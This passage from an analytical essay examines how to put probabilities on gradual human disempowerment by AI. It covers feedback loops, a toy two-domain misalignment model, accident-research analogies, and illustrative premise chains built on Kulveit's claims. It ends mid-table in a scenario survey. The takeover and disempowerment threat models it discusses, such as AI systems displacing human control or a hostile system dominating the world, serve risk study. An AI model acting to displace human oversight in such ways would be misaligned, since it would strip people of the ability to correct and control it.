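The routes in the last section each run from a beginning to an end, but many structural arguments describe loops. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, economic power shapes policy, which then adds to economic power. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. Balancing feedback works against a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. A forecaster who wants to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a loop must first decide where the loop starts.

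### Why a loop has no first step

Suppose a forecaster splits the loop into two premises. The first is that AI companies gain great economic power. The second is that, if they do, governments write rules in their favour. To judge the first premise, she has to consider the rules, because companies grow faster under favourable ones. Say she gives the companies a 60% chance of gaining great power under favourable rules and a 20% chance under strict ones, and thinks both kinds of rules are equally likely. Her probability for the first premise is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 40%.

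Her numbers can still be consistent. Friendly rules account for three quarters of the cases in which the companies gain power (0.30 / 0.40), so the chance of both is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. But she had to estimate the probability of friendly rules before she could estimate the first premise, so putting the steps in order did not make her task easier. Her calculation also covers only one round of feedback. Companies that win friendly rules can grow richer and press for even friendlier ones, which neither premise covers.

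A similar problem arises with longer sequences. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of Kulveit's paper, divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people must align AI and prevent disastrous misuse. In Phase 2, people who hand more decisions to AI outcompete those who hand over fewer, until humanity loses control. Mowshowitz writes that "the actual failure comes after you solve alignment". A forecaster could take this literally and multiply the chance of getting through Phase 1 by the chance of then failing in Phase 2.

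One reader commenting on the review warned against treating the phases as a clear sequence in time, arguing that parts of Phase 2 have already begun and are making Phase 1 harder. For example, some people close to AI development feel that their nation has to win a race and partly deceive themselves about how much control they have over it. Competition could therefore make alignment less likely, and badly aligned AI could leave people less able to limit competition.

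Mowshowitz thinks that asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work as a last resort. The plan might fail if people had already done something irreversible, such as making extremely capable AI generally available. In that case, events during Phase 1 would have largely decided the outcome of Phase 2.

Expectations can reverse the order of the steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios from the viewpoint of sociology and the history of technology. Most accounts of a technological singularity, a point at which AI progress transforms the world, put the technical breakthrough before the social upheaval. Jedlička argues that people may react so strongly to the prospect of a breakthrough that they change the course of AI development before the breakthrough happens. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could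 speed up, restrain or prevent the technology.

He compares this with a bank run, the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of AI catastrophe could instead defeat itself by persuading people to prevent it. In Carlsmith's chain, fear of the fifth step, Disempowerment, could lead to a ban that makes the first step, Possibility, false. A forecaster can allow for this by lowering the probability of the first step, but only after thinking through the later steps and how people would respond to them.

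### A model of two linked domains

A small model makes it easier to see what a list of steps can miss. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Imagine two domains, the economy and the state. Each has a misalignment score, x, which measures how badly the domain serves people. A score of 0 is the level at the start, and 1 is the level beyond which people can't regain control. Three things happen in every period:

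- People correct some of the misalignment in each domain, leaving a share r of it.
- Each domain picks up extra misalignment equal to a share k of the other domain's score.
- New uses of AI add 0.02 to each score.

Both domains start at zero and follow the same rule, so their scores stay equal:

x(next) = r·x + k·x + 0.02 = g·x + 0.02, where g = r + k

If people correct 20% of the misalignment in each period, r is 0.8. A weak link between the domains (k = 0.1) then makes g 0.9, while a stronger link (k = 0.25) makes it 1.05.

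When g is below 1, the score approaches the level at which corrections cancel out the new misalignment. Setting x(next) equal to x gives this level as 0.02 / (1 − g). For g = 0.9, the level is 0.2, which is far from catastrophe. When g is 1 or more, the score keeps growing. For g = 1.05, the score passes 1 after 26 periods.

| g | Score after 5 periods | Score after 26 periods | Level in the long run |
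|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.52 | No limit |
| 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.02 | No limit |

Since g is r + k, it exceeds 1 when k is greater than 1 − r. Misalignment therefore reinforces itself if each domain passes on more of it than people correct.

A list of premises can easily leave this comparison out. For example, the premises might be that AI gives companies more economic power, that companies use that power to influence policy, and that the resulting policy gives them still more power. If each premise has a 95% probability given the earlier ones, the product is about 86%. But all three premises are true whether g is 0.9 or 1.05, so the 86% is the probability that the loop exists, not that it leads to catastrophe. The same applies to Kulveit's fifth claim, that misalignment in one system can worsen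 misalignment in the others, which is true in the model whenever k is above zero.

The forecaster can add a premise about the strength of the loop. Suppose she thinks g is between 0.85 and 1.05 and spreads her credence evenly over that range. A quarter of the range is above 1, so she gives a 25% chance that the score will grow without limit.

The chance that the score ever passes 1 is higher, because values of g between 0.98 and 1 lead to a long-run level above 1. The catastrophic part of the range starts at 0.98, so the probability is 0.07 / 0.20, or 35%. A deadline lowers the chance. Within 30 periods it is only about 8%, because g has to be above roughly 1.033. Within 50 periods it is 25%, and within 100 it is about 33%.

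A single best guess for g would hide all of this risk. At 0.95, the middle of her range, the score levels off at 0.4 and no catastrophe happens. The risk comes entirely from the possibility that the loop is stronger than that.

Early measurements would help only if they were very accurate. After five periods, the scores in the table range from 0.08 to 0.11, although only some of them lead to catastrophe. She could estimate g from two successive scores by subtracting 0.02 from the later one and dividing by the earlier one. But if the earlier score were about 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the later score would change her estimate by 0.1, which is the difference between 0.95 and 1.05. In reality, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, there is no agreed way to measure the score.

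Links of unequal strength make a further difference. If the economy affects the state with strength k₁ and the state affects the economy with strength k₂, then

g = r + √(k₁ × k₂)

Here g is the rate at which both scores eventually multiply, apart from the new misalignment. Suppose r is 0.8 and the economy affects the state strongly, with k₁ = 0.5. If the state doesn't affect the economy at all (k₂ = 0), g is 0.8. If k₂ is 0.125, g is 1.05. A forecaster with overwhelming evidence that rich companies influence governments would still need to know how much those governments can do for the companies in return.

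### The same dispute in accident research

Safety engineers and sociologists have argued for decades about whether chains of events are a good way to understand accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined technologies such as nuclear power and chemical plants. He thought serious accidents were almost inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to intervene. He also warned that extra safety devices can make such systems more complex and create new ways for them to fail.

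Perrow's argument gives less reason to expect disaster from a slow process than from a fast one. The last part of Kasirzadeh's story has both unexpected interactions and tight coupling, because blackouts, market crashes and riots follow one another too quickly for governments to respond. Gradual disempowerment also has many unexpected interactions, but its coupling is much looser. If companies replace workers over thirty years, voters and legislators have time to act.

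Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a more direct case against event chains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). An investigator who explains an accident as a chain has to choose where it starts, and that choice is partly arbitrary. The chain can also leave out slow changes that made the accident possible. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A chain that starts with water getting into a storage tank would do little to explain why several of the plant's safety systems were out of use, including the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool.

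Leveson prefers to treat safety as a problem of control. Operators, managers and regulators each try to keep part of a system within safe limits, relying on information about how it is behaving. An accident happens when their control is inadequate. A researcher applying this approach to gradual disempowerment would ask whether voters, courts and regulators can still detect harm and stop it. The answers would describe the correction in the two-domain model, which might not appear in a chain of events at all.

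Defenders of fault trees can point to their record in nuclear safety. A 1975 American study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents. The study drew attention to small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes, while regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misunderstood what was happening. Analysts have also developed ways to account for a single cause that disables several safeguards at once.

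The defence is much stronger for reactors than for societies. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps and pipes connect, and they have records of how often such parts fail. Nobody has similar records for parliaments and labour markets under advanced AI. Still, the nuclear example suggests that working through a chain of steps can help analysts find neglected dangers, even if the final probability is unreliable.

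### Dividing the loop into periods

A forecaster can turn any loop into a sequence by giving each step a date. For example, the economy in 2030 affects policy in 2035, which affects the economy in 2040. The economy in 2030 and the economy in 2040 are separate variables, so nothing affects itself and the chain rule of probability applies as usual.

Treating each domain in each period as a separate step answers the objection that feedback makes premise decomposition impossible, but it takes far more work. Three domains over ten periods give thirty steps, so the forecaster needs at least thirty conditional judgements instead of Carlsmith's six. Small differences in those judgements also matter more, though few people could explain why they chose 95% for a step instead of 98%. If every step has a 98% chance given the earlier ones, six steps have a combined probability of 89%, and thirty have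 55%. At 95% per step, the results are 74% and 21%.

Thirty judgements also cover only one possible history, such as the one in which all three domains are badly misaligned in every period. If each domain is either aligned or misaligned in each period, there are more than a billion histories (2^30). Many include a recovery in one domain or a temporary decline in another, and some would still end in catastrophe.

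Simplifying assumptions make the full calculation manageable. Suppose each domain's state depends only on the states of all three domains in the previous period. Those three states can occur in eight combinations, so the forecaster needs 8 × 3, or 24, probabilities for each change from one period to the next. She needs three more for the first period, so ten periods require 3 + 9 × 24, or 219. If she also assumes that the same 24 probabilities apply to every change, she needs only 27 in total. The two-domain model simplifies further by representing the loop's strength with a single number.

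The most doubtful assumption is that the rule stays the same. Kasirzadeh argues that as harms build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make the existing ones worse. If she is right, the probabilities have to change as the process continues, and the forecaster has to do most of the work that a fixed rule would have saved.

Anyone estimating these steps also has to choose how long each period lasts. Markets can crash in an afternoon, while a new law may take years. With five-year periods, the economy and the state could influence each other many times within one period. Yearly periods would capture more of these interactions, but three domains over fifty years would need 150 judgements for one possible history.

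### Whether people would resist

The size of g depends partly on how strongly people resist as they lose influence. Jedlička thinks the main gradual scenarios, Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's, are less plausible because they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He writes that the feedback in both papers takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", meaning reinforcing feedback.

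His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which protesters broke threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. Protesters have gone on hunger strike, others have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

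Jedlička doesn't expect everyone to resist. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI loyalists", opposed by those who have lost work or independence. Personal attachment could also win support for AI. He cites a study in which, within days, children formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Other people may resent a system that seems to restrict their freedom, and try to regain it. The spread of AI into homes could therefore strengthen both sides.

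His claim that all the feedback is reinforcing goes too far. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag because she allows for local recoveries. She also discusses a threshold beyond which "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process", which implies that negative feedback can contain it until then. In her account of surveillance, however, resistance makes matters worse, because governments respond to citizens' opposition with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

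Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail, such as AI security forces weakening the threat of revolt. They consider limits on AI's influence too, but regard them as stopgaps. Jedlička acknowledges the point about security forces but objects that the paper discusses conflict only briefly. This criticism is fairer than the claim that the paper leaves out balancing feedback.

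The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether correction gets stronger or weaker as the harm grows. The two-domain model can represent both views if the share that people correct changes when the score passes 0.3.

| Case | Link between domains (k) | Correction up to 0.3 | Correction above 0.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction weakens | 0.15 | 20% | 10% | Passes 1 after 43 periods |
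| Correction strengthens | 0.25 | 20% | 30% | Levels off at 0.4 |

In the first case, g starts at 0.95, and a forecaster who assumed it would stay there would expect the score to level off safely. In the second, g starts at 1.05, and the same assumption would lead her to expect a catastrophe after 26 periods. She would be wrong both times because she measured the loop's strength before people's response changed.

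Jedlička has good historical evidence that people protest against disruptive technology, but weaker evidence that protest changes the outcome. He accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Past movements also had leverage because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers. If we judge from those conflicts, we may overestimate how well people could resist once companies and armies no longer depended on them.

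Jedlička's best answer is that people could resist early. If they react to what they expect AI to do, they can strike, vote and refuse to cooperate while others still need them. It would then matter less that a future population without jobs would be weak, because the decisive conflict would already have happened. But people can react early only if they recognise the danger before it has hurt them much, and in Christiano's and Critch's stories cheap goods and rising wealth make that difficult.

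AI itself might help people respond. In the comments on Mowshowitz's review, someone writing as one of the paper's co-authors defended the view that people could lose influence even if everyone had a loyal AI representative. The commenter was unsure, and said the main question was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between rival states, but they might also use strategies so complicated that the less sophisticated side would refuse any agreement for fear of losing power later.

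The same commenter compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city, with some humans acting as their loyal advocates. The advocates can see what is happening, but other humans who care only about growth become richer and outbid them for the land. Another reader disagreed with the paper and argued that an AI designed as an extension of its user would make that user more powerful instead of replacing them. In the model, people could then correct more of the misalignment as AI improved. The monkeys' advocates fail because helping the monkeys makes them less competitive, so the two commenters partly disagree about how much less competitive loyalty would make an AI.

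A forecaster also has to ask which loop a response affects. An AI company that pauses training after a system behaves dangerously is correcting a visible fault and might prevent a takeover. But if it resumes with better safeguards, other companies still have the same reasons to replace their workers, and the loop between economic and political power is as strong as before. Limiting AI companies' political spending would affect that loop more directly, by weakening the link from the economy to the state. A pause would be better evidence of general correction if it came from concern about people's loss of influence, or if governments used the time to protect that influence.

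Conflict can also increase the danger. Jedlička notes that authorities may suppress an uprising and strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. Suppose g would be 0.95 without a revolt, so the score would level off at 0.4. Suppose also that a revolt is equally likely to lower g to 0.85 or raise it to 1.05. The average value of g is still 0.95, but the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 50%. A scenario that leaves out conflict may therefore make the future look safer than it is.

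He also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over its economy and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a global, permanent loss of influence, so the spread of AI in one region is not enough to support their conclusion.

If three regions had independent values of g, each with the even spread of credence from 0.85 to 1.05, the chance that all three exceeded 1 would be 0.25^3, or about 1.6%, while the chance that at least one did would be 58%. But regions trade, compete and fight wars with one another, so their values of g may affect one another. If a country that limited AI fell behind its rivals and then had to copy them, the highest value of g could eventually spread to the rest. If a country prospered while protecting people's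 influence, others might adopt its rules, and its lower value could spread instead.

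## Putting numbers on the six claims of Gradual Disempowerment

The six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* are the closest thing to a published list of premises for a slow loss of human influence, which makes them a good test of premise decomposition. Kulveit and colleagues gave them no probabilities, so the first step is to check whether anyone else has.

### Estimates that already exist

An October 2026 search of papers and forum posts found no step-by-step probability estimates for gradual disempowerment or multipolar failure, though one may exist in a forum comment or an unpublished paper. The closest estimates give a probability for a whole route to catastrophe or for a single early event.

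Critch, who wrote the production web story, came closest for a competitive route. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he describes "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Humanity then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He gives a 44% chance that this happens between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He says this is 80% of his total for the route, which implies a total of 55%. He separately gives a 35% chance of extinction through loss of control over AI. The two categories don't overlap, so they add up to about 90%.

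Critch divides his estimate by date and by type of catastrophe, but not by step. He expects industrial dehumanization mainly because he thinks a growing and powerful fraction of humanity will be comfortable with human extinction. A reader who doubts this can't tell how much of the 55% depends on it. Nor can a reader tell how much depends on his remedy, which is to keep industries that care for people profitable, so that businesses have an interest in policies that keep people alive. One commenter asked how people could maintain such policies without any economic, political or military power to enforce them. If Critch had given a probability for each step, he and the commenter could each say how much the remedy would change one of them.

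David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the paper in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. According to Rob Wiblin's summary, he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is a single overall estimate, and that definition of doom would also cover a sudden takeover.

Two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, look more like steps. In *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, users put the chance at 34%. The question came from a study in which AI experts looked for the events most informative about catastrophic risk. In *Conditional on the following events*, users gave a 34% chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 if that disempowerment happens, and 8% if it doesn't. Together, these estimates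 imply about a 17% chance of such a population loss (0.34 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.08).

Other figures on the same page contradict the 17% total. Users gave a 13% chance of the population collapse if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. One of those two conditions must hold, so the overall chance can't be above 13%. People had staked very little on either question, and nobody had corrected the inconsistency. The 17% is therefore poor evidence about the risk, but the question shows that someone can define a form of disempowerment as an event with a date.

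Leonard Dung sets out premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that incentives and coordination problems will lead them to build it. But his argument also relies on the technical difficulty of aligning AI. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every system does what its users ask, so assigning a probability to each of Dung's premises would not provide the missing step-by-step probabilities for gradual disempowerment.

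Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write out some of the algebra. They split the probability of a permanent existential outcome, E, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, also happens:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)

A gradual loss of influence can belong to the last term, because it may involve no catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Anyone who considers only catastrophes treats that term as zero, perhaps without noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for any of the terms.

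### Turning the claims into something a forecaster can judge

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that large societal systems serve people fairly well, though not automatically. A person might be 95% confident in this, but it describes the present rather than a future event, so it works better as a starting point than as a step. A more precise version would be that in 2026 people still direct nearly all of the world's spending and make nearly all major decisions in companies and governments.

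The claim that these systems serve people partly because they need human labour and thought is an explanation, but it could be restated as a historical hypothesis that governments less dependent on their citizens' work and taxes gave those citizens less influence, even after allowing for other differences. Researchers could test this by comparing oil-funded states with others.

People could lose their influence even if the hypothesis is false, so multiplying the rest of the chain by the probability that it is true would understate the risk. Suppose a forecaster gives the hypothesis an 80% chance of being true, and puts the chance of people losing their influence at 50% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The total chance is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 44%, whereas multiplying 80% by 50% gives only 40%.

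The next claim is that if these systems rely on people less, people tend to be less able to keep them aligned. It doesn't include a prediction that they will rely on people less. One such prediction is that labour's share of world output will fall below 20% by 2060. This would be an enormous change, since the share in the United States has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Wages would be a worse measure, because workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their economic role. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

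The claim that AI may pursue harmful rewards more effectively is a matter of degree. Because it is worded with "may", a single AI system that found a profitable way to pollute a river would almost be enough to make it true. A forecaster needs to know how much of the economy such systems will control. The claim could be rewritten using one of Kulveit's suggested measures: by 2070, AI systems make most major decisions in the world's thousand largest companies without needing a person's approval.

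That version is easier to check, but it leaves out the bad incentives that the original was about. Automated companies might have good incentives, and anyone using the new version has to allow for that when estimating the later steps.

The claim that misalignment can spread from one system to another describes an interaction, and it was true in the two-domain model no matter how weak the link was. A forecaster could turn the effect of economic power on policy into an event: by 2080, most of the twenty largest economies have rejected or repealed laws requiring human approval of major corporate decisions. This leaves out culture, which would need its own measure.

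The final claim combines three questions: whether people will have lost most of their influence, whether they will ever regain it, and whether a permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe. The first question can use the earlier spending threshold, which is met if people direct less than 20% of the world's spending in every year from 2091 to 2100. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring permanence from a failure to recover by a particular date. That failure should have its own probability, and a claim of permanence needs a separate explanation of why no realistic way to recover remains.

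### A first chain

The table puts the rewritten claims in order. Its probabilities are illustrative, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Where it comes from | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of world output falls below 20% by 2060 | The prediction missing from the claim about reliance on people | 50% | 50% |
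| By 2070, AI systems make most major decisions in the thousand largest companies without human approval | The claim about harmful rewards | 60% | 30% |
| By 2080, most of the twenty largest economies have rejected or repealed laws requiring that approval | The claim about interaction | 50% | 15% |
| People direct less than 20% of the world's spending in every year from 2091 to 2100 | The final claim | 60% | 9% |
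| People never regain the lost influence | The final claim | 80% | 7.2% |
| The permanent loss is an existential catastrophe | The final claim | 50% | 3.6% |

Statisticians and legal researchers could check, at least roughly, whether the first four steps had happened. The probabilities of those steps multiply to 9%. Including the last two steps, permanence and the value judgement, which nobody could check in 2100, reduces the product to 3.6%.

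People may disagree most about the value judgement. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks people could in principle plan for a future they don't control and still make it good, but that this would be very hard, especially if they lost control unintentionally. Someone who shared his pessimism might replace the 50% with 90%, which would raise the product to about 6.5%.

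The table leaves out the description of the present and the explanation of it because including them would lower the result without adding any information about the future. If a forecaster had included them at 95% and 80%, the result would have dropped to 2.7%.

The dates also exclude some futures in which people lose their influence. If labour's share fell below 20% in 2065, the chain would fail at its first step, even though people might still lose all their influence by 2090. The 9% is the probability of losing influence in this order and by these dates, so it is a lower bound on the chance that people direct less than 20% of spending throughout the 2090s.

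### A shorter chain

A simpler calculation uses only three steps:

- AI displaces most human participation, so that labour's share of output falls below 20% by 2060: 50%
- Attempts at correction fail, and people direct less than 20% of spending in every year from 2091 to 2100: 40%
- The loss is permanent and existential: 40%

The product is 8%, more than twice the result of the first, longer chain. The difference comes from the middle steps, which estimate the chance that people lose influence once AI has displaced most workers. The longer chain puts this at 18% (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60), and the shorter one at 40%. Both chains have the same first step, and permanence and the value judgement together come to 40% in both (0.80 × 0.50 in the longer chain).

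One person could hold both views without contradicting herself. The 18% covers only futures in which companies stop asking for human approval and governments let them. Given mass displacement, those two things happen together 30% of the time (0.60 × 0.50). In the other 70%, people could lose their influence in some other way. If x is the chance of that, then

40% = 18% + 70% × x

so x is about 31%. The forecaster can now ask herself whether she believes this number. Suppose companies still need human approval, or governments have insisted on it. Is there really a 31% chance that people end up directing less than a fifth of all spending anyway? If the managers who give approval follow AI advice on everything, 31% might be reasonable. If she thinks it is far too high, she should lower the 40% or raise some of the numbers in the longer chain.

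The gap may also reflect a bias, because Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. When he tried to make his own probabilities consistent, his long and short chains of premises both came to about 5%.

The shorter chain includes routes that the longer one leaves out, but it puts most of the argument into a single probability about "correction". That probability has to cover elections, strikes, courts, taxes, consumer boycotts and social norms, so someone who trusts courts but not elections can't show that in their answer.

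Duvenaud describes one way correction could go wrong. If people's only income came from the government, many would become something like full-time activists, because campaigning would be the only way for their group to get more. They might also have to compete with millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and deserving. In this scenario, people are very active in politics and still lose. A forecaster might raise the 40% because of it, but readers could not tell why from the number alone.

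Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI, human agency erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They stress that the first step doesn't establish that the others will follow, because people may keep the ability to change their minds. They also separate losing influence from losing the means to regain it. This distinction is useful because a parliament might stop using a power long before it loses it.

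A conditional probability can also get worse when a policy works, so reporting it alone can make the policy look like a failure. In the shorter chain, displacement has a 50% chance and correction then fails 40% of the time, so people lose their influence in 20% of futures. New laws might reduce the chance of displacement to 35%, with 13 of the 15 percentage points removed coming from futures in which people would have recovered anyway. The chance of losing influence would then fall from 20% to 18%, but the chance that correction fails after displacement would rise from 40% to 51% (18/35).

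### What happens when safeguards are linked

"Correction" is hard to put a number on partly because several safeguards may fail together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 50% chance of failing to protect human influence, and people lose their influence only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Now suppose each failure raises the chance of the next to 90%. The chance of losing all the safeguards becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%. That is more than three times the earlier figure, even though each safeguard can be just as reliable overall as before.

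| Chance that the next safeguard fails after the previous one has failed | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 12.5% |
| 70% | 24.5% |
| 90% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

A forecaster also has to estimate what happens when a safeguard holds. For the state to keep its overall 50% chance of failing, it must fail only 10% of the time when the economy has protected people: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. The same applies to culture and the state. All three safeguards then hold in 40.5% of futures, all fail in another 40.5%, and the results are mixed in only 19%. If she thought the state would still fail half the time when the economy held, its overall chance of failing would be 70%, and her starting assumption of 50% would be wrong.

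Kulveit and colleagues give two kinds of reason to expect strong links. Failure in one system can cause failure in another. For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. The same incentives can also weaken several systems separately, since AI may offer companies the cheap labour they want, states an advantage over their rivals, and individuals pleasant company. Limits on corporate lobbying would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

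*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt the 10% in its discussion of "shifted burdens", where protecting one system can put another at risk. A state that blocks harmful AI-made content gains power over what its citizens read and believe. Giving voters more power over the state leaves it more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If the state failed 40% of the time when the economy held, instead of 10%, its overall chance of failing would be 65%. The 50% figure for the state would then be wrong even before considering the links between systems.

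*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models ignore such links by assuming their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. It explains that modellers are tempted to make it because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Three safeguards have only three pairs, so a forecaster could at least make a rough judgement about each pair.

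### A flowchart without probabilities

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, has already modeled gradual loss of control as a series of steps. The paper has a flowchart for each of six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The flowchart for gradual loss of control is based on the economic part of Kulveit's paper. In it, capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces people from jobs that pay enough to live on, so they can no longer afford basic needs.

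An arrow in this flowchart means one thing leads to the next in the example scenario. It doesn't show how often this would happen, how long it would take or how strong the effect would be. The flowchart is meant to help find places where people could intervene. With a biological weapon, they could make the AI tool less capable or prepare better for a pandemic. With gradual loss of control, Chin thinks it would be hard to act at the start, because people want capable AI. Most of the effort would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

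Someone could add probabilities to the arrows. For example, there might be a 90% chance that capable AI leads to widespread use, a 60% chance that this displaces most workers, and a 10% chance that they then can't afford food and housing. The product is 5.4%, but it covers only absolute disempowerment. The 10% would have to account for savings, shares, pensions, charity and every possible welfare policy, none of which appears as a step between losing a job and being unable to buy food.

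The flowchart's path also runs in one direction. It doesn't show unemployed people voting for a different government or rich companies using their money to change the law. Yet Chin classifies the risk as multi-agent and non-linear, meaning that it involves many actors, feedback and cascading effects. The flowchart illustrates one possible history of the process but leaves out the features that Chin considers most characteristic of it. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which follows Leveson in treating safety as a control problem.

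Chin also combines two scenarios that need different calculations. The written definition follows Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which needs a trigger, but the flowchart follows Kulveit's argument, which doesn't. Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices. The crash is a good example of automated systems interacting in ways nobody planned, but it is weak evidence for a permanent loss because prices recovered within half an hour.

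Chin left out probabilities on purpose. The paper maps causes qualitatively and lists the lack of quantitative modelling among its limitations. Each flowchart shows only one scenario, so even a complete set of probabilities would not give the total risk. The other five flowcharts have no probabilities either, so their absence from this one doesn't show that gradual loss of control is especially hard to estimate.

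### How much of the difficulty is in the subject

Researchers have estimated some other AI risks in more detail. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that combine the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they cause. The modellers can use records of past attacks as a baseline, although those records are incomplete and often don't show whether AI was involved. Anyone estimating the risk of gradual disempowerment has no comparable record of societies that stopped needing human labour.

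Modellers already have basic tools for giving every step a probability and calculating, for example, the annual chance of a particular failure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so anyone using them for gradual disempowerment would have to give each step a date or use an extended version. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests network models that could represent feedback and cascading failures, but leaves them for future work.

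Most people who build such models have chosen other subjects. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. They excluded questions specific to labour displacement, though they think some of their methodological questions may apply there too. They also found in their review that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, so the lack of numbers is not limited to structural risk.

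Formal definitions of gradual disempowerment are at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework to define it clearly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has one for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is what the person could have achieved without the adviser minus what they can expect to achieve while relying on it, both judged by the person's original goals. The index measures how much influence one person has lost, not how likely a whole society is to lose it. It also assumes that the person's goals stay the same, which would be a serious limitation in a model of culture.

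Forecasters could start work on the first four steps of the trial chain now. Labour's share of output has a long statistical history, researchers could survey large companies about who approves their decisions, and lawyers could track the relevant laws. The share of spending that people direct needs a better definition, but agreeing on one is ordinary research. Nobody seems to have asked a panel of forecasters for these probabilities, or for the chance that one safeguard fails after another has failed. This suggests that the calculation up to the 9% is missing mostly because nobody has done the work. The answers might still be poor, since forecasters have little experience of changes this large.

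More work would help less with the last two steps. Better theories could explain why a loss of influence might become permanent, but nobody could confirm the answer by 2100. If people remained safe and comfortable, whether that loss was an existential catastrophe would depend partly on values, so two forecasters who agreed on every fact could still multiply the 7.2% by very different numbers.

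## Estimating the risk without a chain of premises

People can judge how likely a structural catastrophe is without giving a probability for each step towards it. Some researchers have divided the risk from AI among several scenarios. Others have given a single probability for the whole outcome, known as a holistic estimate, and a few have begun to measure how AI affects people's control over their own lives. Simulations, conditional forecasts and a method from climate science could also help, though each is suited to a somewhat different question.

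### A survey of scenarios

In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading research organisations. Seventy-five replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
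| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
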